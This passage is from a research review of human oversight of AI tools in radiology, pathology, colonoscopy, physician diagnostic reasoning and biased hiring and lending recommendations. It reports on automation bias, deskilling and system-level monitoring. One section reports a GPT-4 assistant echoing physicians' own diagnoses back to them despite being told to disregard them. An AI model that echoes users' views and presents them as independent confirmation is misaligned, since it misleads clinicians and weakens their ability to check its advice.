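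An experienced reader can inspect a false alarm and reject it, but when the tool misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to inspect and has to keep searching an image that the tool has apparently cleared. Eye tracking in the Nottingham study fits this explanation, though the change was small. For cancers the tool had missed, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it.

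Older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms caused a similar problem. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite an analysis in which the software slightly raised the share of cancers found by less skilled readers, by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled. A tool that misses cancers can hurt a skilled reader's results more because she would have found more of those cancers on her own. An employer therefore cannot assume that a senior professional will oversee AI safely.

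### A tool that was wrong in 2% of cases

The pathology trial looks far more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that reads digital slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital each judged 658 cases with and without the tool's prediction, four weeks apart and in random order. For each case, they answered one of four questions, such as whether a tumour was malignant or which organ it had started in. With the tool, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and all eight pathologists improved. The median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds.

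The tool was wrong on 15 of the 658 cases, which gave 120 readings with a wrong prediction. The pathologists adopted the wrong prediction in 93 of these readings (77.5%), reached the correct diagnosis in 26, and made a different wrong diagnosis in one. These specialists therefore accepted wrong predictions about as often as the least experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment gave wrong ratings.

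Guo and colleagues arrived at the figure of 12 by counting "strict" harm only when the AI's prediction was wrong, the same pathologist had been right without AI, and the pathologist then adopted the prediction. In the other 81 cases where a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the tool probably did not cause the error. This is a sensible way to measure harm done by the tool, but it is too lenient as a measure of oversight, because an overseer is supposed to catch the tool's errors and the pathologists caught none of these 93.

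In 12 readings, a pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one when the AI prediction was wrong. These cases of strict harm make up 0.2% of all assisted readings and 10% of the 120 with a wrong prediction. But strict harm was possible only in the 34 of those 120 readings where the pathologist had been right without AI, and it occurred in 35% of them. When the prediction was right, pathologists who had been right on their own ended up wrong in 20 of 4,347 readings, or 0.5%. Part of this difference may be because the tool failed on hard cases, where a second look is more likely to change someone's mind anyway.

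### Why the studies disagree

The studies seem to conflict mostly because the AI's error rate differed between them. The AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms in the main part of the 2023 experiment, 47% of the Nottingham mammograms and half of the Munich scans, but only 2.3% of the pathology cases. Researchers add extra errors to keep the number of readings manageable, which makes total harm look larger than it would be in practice. It is less certain how the extra errors affect the share of wrong readings that people accept. People who see many errors may become suspicious, in which case these studies understate how readily a busy professional accepts a rare one.

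Planted errors also differ from real ones because they can fall on images that a competent reader would find easy, while a real tool tends to fail where people also fail. Working alone, the pathologists were right in 83% of all readings but in only 28% of those where the tool was wrong. The tool could therefore spoil few correct diagnoses, which kept strict harm low, but the pathologists also had little chance of correcting its errors. The Nottingham readers could find 71% of the missed cancers on their own, so there was much more scope for strict harm.

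The error formula combines these rates. In the table, m includes every wrong final answer after a wrong suggestion, even when the reader rejected the suggested category and chose another wrong one.

| Readers | AI error rate (e) | Wrong after a wrong suggestion (m) | Wrong after a right suggestion (f) | Errors per 1,000, AI alone | Errors per 1,000, reader with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, planted errors | 30% | 80.2% | 20.3% | 300 | 383 |
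| Very experienced radiologists, planted errors | 30% | 54.5% | 17.7% | 300 | 287 |
| Pathologists, lung tool | 2.3% | 78.3% | 6.7% | 23 | 83 |

Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the AI's output, and only slightly. With AI, the pathologists made far fewer errors than the 168 per 1,000 they made alone, but still more than three times as many as the tool. Across 5,264 readings, they corrected 26 of the tool's errors but gave a wrong diagnosis in 344 readings where the tool was right. In 324 of those 344, the pathologist had been wrong without AI and was still wrong when the tool displayed the correct answer. Under-reliance therefore led to far more wrong diagnoses than automation bias did. To reduce the total number of errors with this tool, a reviewer would have to reject fewer than about one in 200 of its correct predictions.

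Senior pathologists came closer to the tool's accuracy than less senior ones, but even the best of them was right in 96.5% of cases with AI, compared with 97.7% for the tool alone.

The 97.7% applies to four narrow questions at one hospital, so it does not show that a hospital can do without pathologists. When Guo and colleagues used the tool to predict from the main tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, it was wrong for 103 of 386 patients, mostly because it predicted spread that had not occurred. Someone who knows only about its high accuracy on the first four questions could trust its lymph node predictions far too much.

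The pathologists in the trial did not see how confident the tool was in each prediction, which could have helped them decide which cases to check most carefully. All 120 readings with a wrong prediction came from the roughly one-third of cases where the tool was least confident. But in those cases, the pathologists were right only 87.0% of the time with AI, while the tool alone was right 93.8% of the time. Showing them which cases to check would probably not be enough unless they also had additional information, such as another stain or a colleague's opinion.

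### Screening programmes where the AI is usually right

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this standard double reading with AI-supported reading in ordinary patients, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to one or the other. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

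Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Each radiologist formed an impression from the unmarked images before looking at them with the AI's marks.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. According to Sánchez, radiologists also had 44% fewer readings with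 AI, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

So a team can do better with AI even though its members are prone to automation bias, but this doesn't prove that they catch the AI's errors. MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and the pathologists also did well on that kind of comparison. To measure how much the radiologists contribute as overseers, researchers would have to compare the team with the AI alone.

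In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI. After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

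The tool tagged examinations that looked clearly normal and raised an alert if a radiologist was about to clear one that looked highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second reader might have found some of these cancers anyway. In this arrangement the AI was checking the radiologist, who had already read the images without its help.

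Radiologists oversaw the AI when they read examinations it had tagged "normal". They spent a median of 16 seconds on each, about half the time they spent on untagged ones. Among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer and 1,885 did not. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Whether reading them is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to frighten a woman without cancer by recalling her.

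The control group provides a rough test of automation bias. The AI also assessed that group's mammograms, but the radiologists could not see its tags. They found 25 cancers in 107,164 tagged examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 where the tags were available. At the higher rate, radiologists would have found about 16 more cancers in the AI group. The numbers are small, the groups were not randomised, and often only one of the two readers in the AI group used the tool. If the difference is real, it is the Nottingham effect in ordinary practice, though 16 cancers is far fewer than the 204 found after alerts.

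Radiologists can also distrust a useful tool. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of about 55,000 women in Stockholm, AI worked as a third reader beside two radiologists. The trade news site DOTmed reports that the radiologists recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI but 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, even though the AI's flags more often turned out to be cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers worried that radiologists accepted wrong AI flags too readily and correct ones too seldom.

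A reader, human or AI, can be right about most mammograms and still miss a large share of cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 NHS mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2%. These rates imply that, per 1,000 women, the AI would miss about 8 cancers and raise about 56 false alarms, while the human would miss about 10 and raise about 47. The human therefore makes fewer errors in total but misses more cancers. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible at screening.

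When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it influence care, its scores no longer matched those in the earlier data, and they had to recalibrate the threshold at which it flags a mammogram. Detecting such a shift is a task for system-level oversight. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a much larger trial, launched in November, will include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

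## Whether AI training protects physicians from wrong advice

Experienced radiologists and pathologists often accept wrong AI readings, so medical expertise alone is not enough protection. Teaching doctors about AI might help, and the AI Act's duty to support AI literacy is based on that idea. But researchers in Lahore found in 2025 that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong. The same group later raised physicians' scores with an automated warning.

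### Twenty hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the first trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 44 participants were registered physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

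Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written cases. They could use or ignore diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o, and could also consult ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

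| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three vignettes on which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group averaged about 62% on the three with planted errors, on both measures. Its first-choice diagnosis would then have been wrong in about 38% of the vignettes with errors, compared with under 10% in the group with good advice. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

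The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but not how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25, in which case the course prevented almost half the damage. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either good or flawed advice. The benefit of training would be how many fewer points trained physicians lost from flawed advice than untrained physicians did.

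The study also had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine automation bias, in which bad advice misled physicians, with the loss of the help that good advice would have given them. Even a physician who ignored every wrong recommendation might have scored lower than a colleague who received correct ones.

Some researchers are more optimistic about training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians may benefit more from an LLM after AI-literacy training. But benefiting from good advice is a different skill from catching bad advice, and a course that makes physicians more willing to consult a chatbot could improve only the first.

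Evidence from real clinics is also less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from notes by those who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, which the researchers take as evidence that physicians did not simply copy the chatbot. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the physicians would have written anyway. The researchers did not plant errors in the assessments, so the study provides little evidence about how these physicians would handle a wrong one.

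### A warning from three other models

In their second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help physicians decide which advice to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* covers 72 AI-trained physicians who assessed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the advice. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test, and a warning signal for each case. The signal worked in four steps:

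1. ChatGPT-5.1 produced its advice on the vignette.
2. Three LLMs from different model families each assessed the accuracy of that advice.
3. The system averaged their ratings.
4. The physician saw the average as a number and as a coloured traffic light beside the advice.

Suppose the three models rated a recommendation at 90, 35 and 25 out of 100. The average is 50, so the physician would have reason to check that case more carefully than one rated 95. The physician would still have to find out whether anything is wrong and what the right diagnosis is.

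Physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could range from very small to about as large as the whole loss in the first trial. These physicians received both the test accuracy and the case-by-case signal, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The average score also doesn't show how often physicians rejected good advice because it had a poor rating.

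Both groups had AI training, and the better results in one group came from an automated check made up of three more AI systems and a screen that displayed their assessment. This is encouraging for hospitals, because adding a warning to a screen is easier than changing how hundreds of doctors think. It is weaker evidence for relying on physicians' own vigilance.

The signal may also work less well on real errors, which tend to occur in harder cases than planted errors do. If ChatGPT gets a hard case wrong, the other models may make the same mistake, as the five comparison models sometimes did in the head CT study by Fang and colleagues. The traffic light would then be green even though the advice was wrong, and a physician who had learned to trust the light might check less than she would have without it. Someone therefore has to compare the ratings with patients' eventual diagnoses, which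 is system-level oversight of the warning.

### When physicians leave out good advice

Accepting wrong advice is only half of the problem. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) introduced a test of medical advice based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. The researchers later added a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans in April 2026. Each handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked.

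The score combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of a plan's actions that the experts considered appropriate, and recall (R) is the share of all appropriate actions that the plan included. Both give more weight to actions with more serious consequences:

score = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 64%, so a physician who makes few wrong recommendations can still score poorly by omitting correct ones.

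Physicians scored modestly higher when they could use AI, but still below many AI systems working alone. Some barely used the tool. In the 222 cases where physicians used the GPT-5.4 chat, they sent an average of 1.8 messages. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out of the plan. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all of its suggestions to their plans, good and bad, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's advice, so the physicians also knew things that the AI had missed.

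The scoring may explain part of the shortfall. An automated grader compared each plan with the experts' ratings, and it often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A doctor may leave out counselling or a follow-up visit that she would arrange anyway. But the instructions asked for complete plans, and the same grader scored the AI systems' plans.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better workflow would help. They customized GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the clinician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. The AI gave its opinion first in one group, while physicians in the other wrote down their own answers before consulting it.

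| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's opinion | 75% |
| Physicians who gave their opinion first, after AI review | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians using either workflow clearly outscored physicians working without AI. Neither group outscored the AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which access to ordinary GPT-4 raised physicians' scores only from 74% to 76%, also within the range of chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring, and attribute their larger gain to the workflow, but their participants also had more experience with generative AI, which may explain some of the gain.

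These results also help explain the gap in the first Lahore trial. Good advice improved the American physicians' results by 7 to 10 points. If it helped physicians in Lahore as much, losing it would account for roughly a third of the estimated gap on the three altered vignettes, and misleading advice would account for the rest. This is a rough guide because the countries, models and vignettes all differed.

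Seeing the AI's opinion sometimes made physicians' answers worse. Among physicians who answered before seeing it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The average effect was positive, but a hospital would want to know how serious the 12 declines were. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of an article in the medical journal JAMA, raises the opposite concern, that a physician's supervision may sometimes make an AI system less accurate, as it did in the lung pathology trial.

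The trials show that a physician's review does not guarantee a better answer, even when she has plenty of time and knows she is in a study of AI. They do not prove that a hospital should remove the physician. Vignettes supply the history, examination and test results that a doctor must normally gather herself, and an AI given incomplete or mistaken information could do much worse.

### What physicians need in order to check AI advice

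Overseeing an AI tool's advice on individual cases requires clinical knowledge, knowledge of how the tool fails, the ability to form a judgement before seeing its output, and feedback on what later happened to the patients. A 20-hour course can introduce the tool's failures and the skill of forming a judgement first. Clinical knowledge takes years of medical training, and feedback on patients depends mostly on the employer.

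A physician who is suspicious of AI advice but does not know the disease still cannot tell whether the advice is right. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results. Some errors, however, take little expertise to catch. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever, although the usual threshold is 100.4°F (38°C). A participant who had read the vignette carefully pointed this out, and the AI corrected the error.

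In the tests by Wu and colleagues, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, while courses on AI often warn about invented facts. Checking each line of the advice would not reveal an omission, so a physician has to ask what is missing, such as an urgent test. The models also did worse when the researchers changed details of a case that should have made no difference, so it may be worth describing a difficult case in a second way and comparing the answers.

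Physicians should also learn not to treat an AI's explanation as proof that its advice is correct. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study they cite, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

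Knowledge of a tool's failures goes out of date. The Lahore group used ChatGPT-4o in its first trial and ChatGPT-5.1 in its second, about a year later. A physician who had learned the older model's typical mistakes could check the newer model for mistakes it no longer tends to make and miss the ones it does. Someone has to test each new version and tell its users what has changed.

A physician who forms a judgement before seeing the system's output has something to compare it with. Sánchez recommends that clinicians think of possible diagnoses before they consult the system, treat its answer as one piece of evidence, and investigate any disagreement. However, among participants who followed the instructions in the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took 92 seconds longer when the physician answered first, which would add up to 46 minutes a day at 30 such cases.

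Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage in having physicians answer before seeing the AI's opinion. For the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But this AI was usually right, so physicians who followed it would tend to do well. Answering first may protect physicians against wrong advice, but the trial included no planted errors to test this. The best order may therefore depend on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

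The way physicians ask for a second opinion can also mislead them. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, compared with 3% where the AI had gone first. Instructing the AI to disregard the physician's answers did not always prevent this. A physician could easily mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation, so it would be safer to write down her diagnosis where the AI cannot see it and compare it with the AI's afterwards.

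Without feedback, physicians cannot learn whether they trust the tool too much or too little. A doctor who follows wrong advice and sends a patient home may never hear that another hospital found the real cause a week later. Even years of daily use may not reveal a tool's failures. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose poor performance staff had not noticed in routine use. When outside researchers tested it, the model had only a 63% chance of rating a patient who developed sepsis as higher risk than one who did not, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital that wants its physicians to learn from outcomes has to collect them and report them back.

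### Whether reliance on AI erodes skill

A physician may be good at checking an AI tool when it is introduced but gradually get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI software marks possible polyps on the screen. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

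Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

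Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without the tool. Such experienced doctors seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to find adenomas. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected over-reliance. If that is right, the doctors might recover quickly once they knew about the problem.

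The patients and the workload had also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not rule out that the doctors were in more of a hurry.

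The detection rate with AI is another reason for caution. It was 25.3%, below the doctors' 28.4% before they had any AI, although this difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue that those trials may exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. But the rates with and without AI would also both be lower if the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

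A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after introduction |
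|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | Any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group of Norwegian doctors performed significantly better or worse without AI than they had before using it. The experienced doctors' result is still compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish decline. The study also left out the smallest polyps, which are easy to overlook. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their growing experience could have hidden some harm from relying on AI.

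A Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI remained so in the rooms without it, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. *Reply to Henry and East* warns that studies of this question have differed too much in length, patients and methods to support firm conclusions. For now, the Polish result is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it does not prove that AI destroys skill.

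Losing some unaided skill might be acceptable if the tool were always available and reliable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a response to the Polish study, argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a polyp. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

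A simple model shows how much depends on the tool. Let a be the share of adenomas that the AI marks and h the share that the doctor would find without it. If the doctor accepts every correct mark and finds the same share of the adenomas that the AI misses, then:

share found together = a + (1 − a) × h

Suppose the AI marks 90% of adenomas, and the share a doctor finds without it falls from 70% to 60%. Together they now find 96% instead of 97%, a drop nobody is likely to notice. If a new camera reduces the AI's share to 60%, the same loss of skill lowers the total from 88% to 84%. With the AI switched off, the total falls by the full 10 points. This calculation probably overstates how much the doctor adds, since adenomas that the AI misses are probably harder to see. But it shows how a hospital can lose much of its protection against AI failures while its results still look excellent.

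To prevent this, van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox also recommends that employers require such practice, as airlines require pilots to practise flying without autopilot. When the tool helps, patients lose that benefit if doctors practise on them without it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it, so simulation may be the better choice for trainees. None of the colonoscopy studies tested how much practice is enough.

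A single doctor could not easily detect her own decline either. In 100 colonoscopies, chance alone can move a detection rate of 28% by about 9 percentage points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 examinations from before it switched the AI on and 820 from after. It would usually have to combine the results of many doctors and start recording them before the AI was introduced.

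## Whether recruiters and loan officers correct biased recommendations

A single applicant's file rarely shows that a recruiter discriminated, whereas a biopsy can show that a radiologist misread a mammogram. Researchers can still measure discrimination across many decisions. Two large experiments found that people who review biased recommendations pass on some of the bias, even when they reject most of them.

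### The European Commission's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, tested 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who make such decisions for a living, half of them in human resources (HR) and half in retail banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). About 44% had more than five years' experience, and more than half used decision-support software at work.

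The applicants were also real people, 528 members of the public who had first done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood for their performance in a job. In the other, they decided how much they would pay back if someone lent them 100 points and they turned it into 300. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The fair AI used only age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

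Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. A group of 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic affected it. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose performed.

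Counting the women they chose would not have been enough to measure discrimination, because the women might have had better interviews or lower incomes than the men. The researchers therefore estimated how much each difference between two applicants changed the first one's chances:

chance of choosing applicant 1 = 50% + effect of gender + effect of nationality + effects of age, education, income and interview score

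Without AI, when a man and a woman were otherwise alike, professionals chose the woman about 54% of the time, about 4 percentage points more than if gender had no effect. This preference came from the HR professionals. The bankers showed no clear preference by gender or nationality, but gave more weight to income.

### Whether the professionals followed the AI

The Joint Research Centre has described the result in two ways that seem to conflict. The conference abstract *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes* reports that overseers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. *Fair decision-making* (2024), a news article from the Centre's EU Policy Lab, reports that they largely ignored it.

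The full report shows that "largely ignored" is closer to the truth. Even when the applicants' grades were two levels apart, the widest gap in the experiment, professionals chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. They would have matched the AI's advice 50% of the time by tossing a coin, and 55% by following the AI in one choice out of ten and tossing a coin for the rest.

A better grade from the AI raised an applicant's chances even after the researchers accounted for the applicant's characteristics. But the fair AI had no more influence than the discriminatory one, and the professionals rated the two as equally fair despite the warning. How much they said they had relied on the AI was also unrelated to how closely they had followed it, so an employer can't measure reliance by asking staff.

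The professionals lost money by ignoring the advice. With or without AI, they chose about as well as someone picking at random. The borrowers they chose repaid between 107 and 110 points on average, compared with 115 if they had always followed the fair AI and 120 if they had always followed the discriminatory one. These figures may exaggerate the AI's skill, because the researchers did not test it on a separate set of applicants. But they illustrate an awkward problem for employers, since the discriminatory AI was more profitable to follow.

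### Less gender bias, but no gain on nationality

With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, so "less gender bias" in summaries of the experiment means that men were less disadvantaged. The discriminatory AI favoured men, so it also worked against the professionals' existing preference. In the full report's detailed results, this AI reduced the preference for women overall and reversed it among male professionals. But Gaudeul and colleagues' conference paper, which has the same title as the abstract, describes an overall reversal that put women at a disadvantage.

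The fair AI brought no such gain on nationality. German professionals were less likely to choose Italian applicants both without AI and with the fair AI. The discriminatory AI reduced Italian applicants' chances further. Its effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians without AI.

The fair AI ignored nationality, but the professionals could still see it in the file and act on their own preference. Removing a characteristic from an AI's inputs may not make the AI fair, because other information can stand in for it, as a home address can for race. The AI experts the researchers consulted raised the same doubt about this definition of fairness.

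The researchers also tested whether a fair AI could help a biased person discriminate more precisely. Suppose an employer will hire a woman over a man only if he thinks her work is at least two points better, and it is actually one point better. Without AI, he might overestimate the difference as three points and hire her. With an accurate estimate from the AI, he would hire the man. The researchers found no sign of this effect, as professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

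Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in the conference paper that they observed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an AI's advice, rather than automation bias. This fairly describes the individual choices, but the professionals' distrust did not protect applicants, because the AI's small influence on each choice changed how often Italians were chosen.

The experiment greatly simplified hiring and lending. Adding up numbers is not much like a real job, the professionals earned only a few euros from their choices, and they knew six things about each applicant. The experiment therefore gives better evidence on how people combine an AI's recommendations with their own preferences than on how much discrimination occurs in a real bank.

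### Company interests, norms and training

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Such a small sample can suggest reasons for the results but can't show how common those reasons are. The interviewees generally saw their role as representing their employer. One banker said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some said they would follow company instructions that favoured certain applicants, even if they noticed that an AI recommendation was biased.

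Company norms did little to help them resist bias. Of the 1,411 professionals, 71% said their employer had a diversity policy, but most interviewees did not know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. When interviewees described ethics rules at work, they mostly talked about data privacy. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

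They also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but not whether someone it turned down would have repaid. A loan officer can therefore reject good applicants for years without any sign of a mistake.

The AI considered an applicant's characteristics together, but the researchers' on-screen explanation split its grade into separate parts. This led many of the interviewees to think that the AI considered each characteristic separately, while they could judge how the characteristics fit together. Overseers need to learn what such explanations leave out, or they may override a tool for a fault it doesn't have.

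Loan officers are still well placed to correct some errors. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, gives the examples of an applicant whose income has changed suddenly because of parental benefits and one who can offer property as collateral. An automated system might reject both, but a person who reads the file could see that they can repay. One interviewee said that staff at their bank were allowed to depart from the AI's suggestion if they could justify it. In such cases, the loan officer has both the information and the authority to oversee individual decisions usefully.

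The freedom to override AI recommendations also lets people act on their own biases. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that employers train overseers about bias, tell them when to override, and review their overrides as well as the AI's output. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test any of these measures.

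### Résumé screening at the University of Washington

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed biased recommendations much more closely. Its 528 participants screened résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student or cultural groups signalled their race. Each round included White candidates and similarly qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic ones.

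HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes the participants only as being from the US, and they were not a sample of HR professionals. The researchers asked participants about their hiring experience and found that it made no difference to how they responded to the AI.

The researchers invented the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias:

- Neutral recommendations included one White and one non-White candidate.
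- Moderately biased recommendations favoured White candidates 61% to 84% of the time, depending on the job and the groups. These rates came from tests of real language models. Other participants saw the same bias in reverse.
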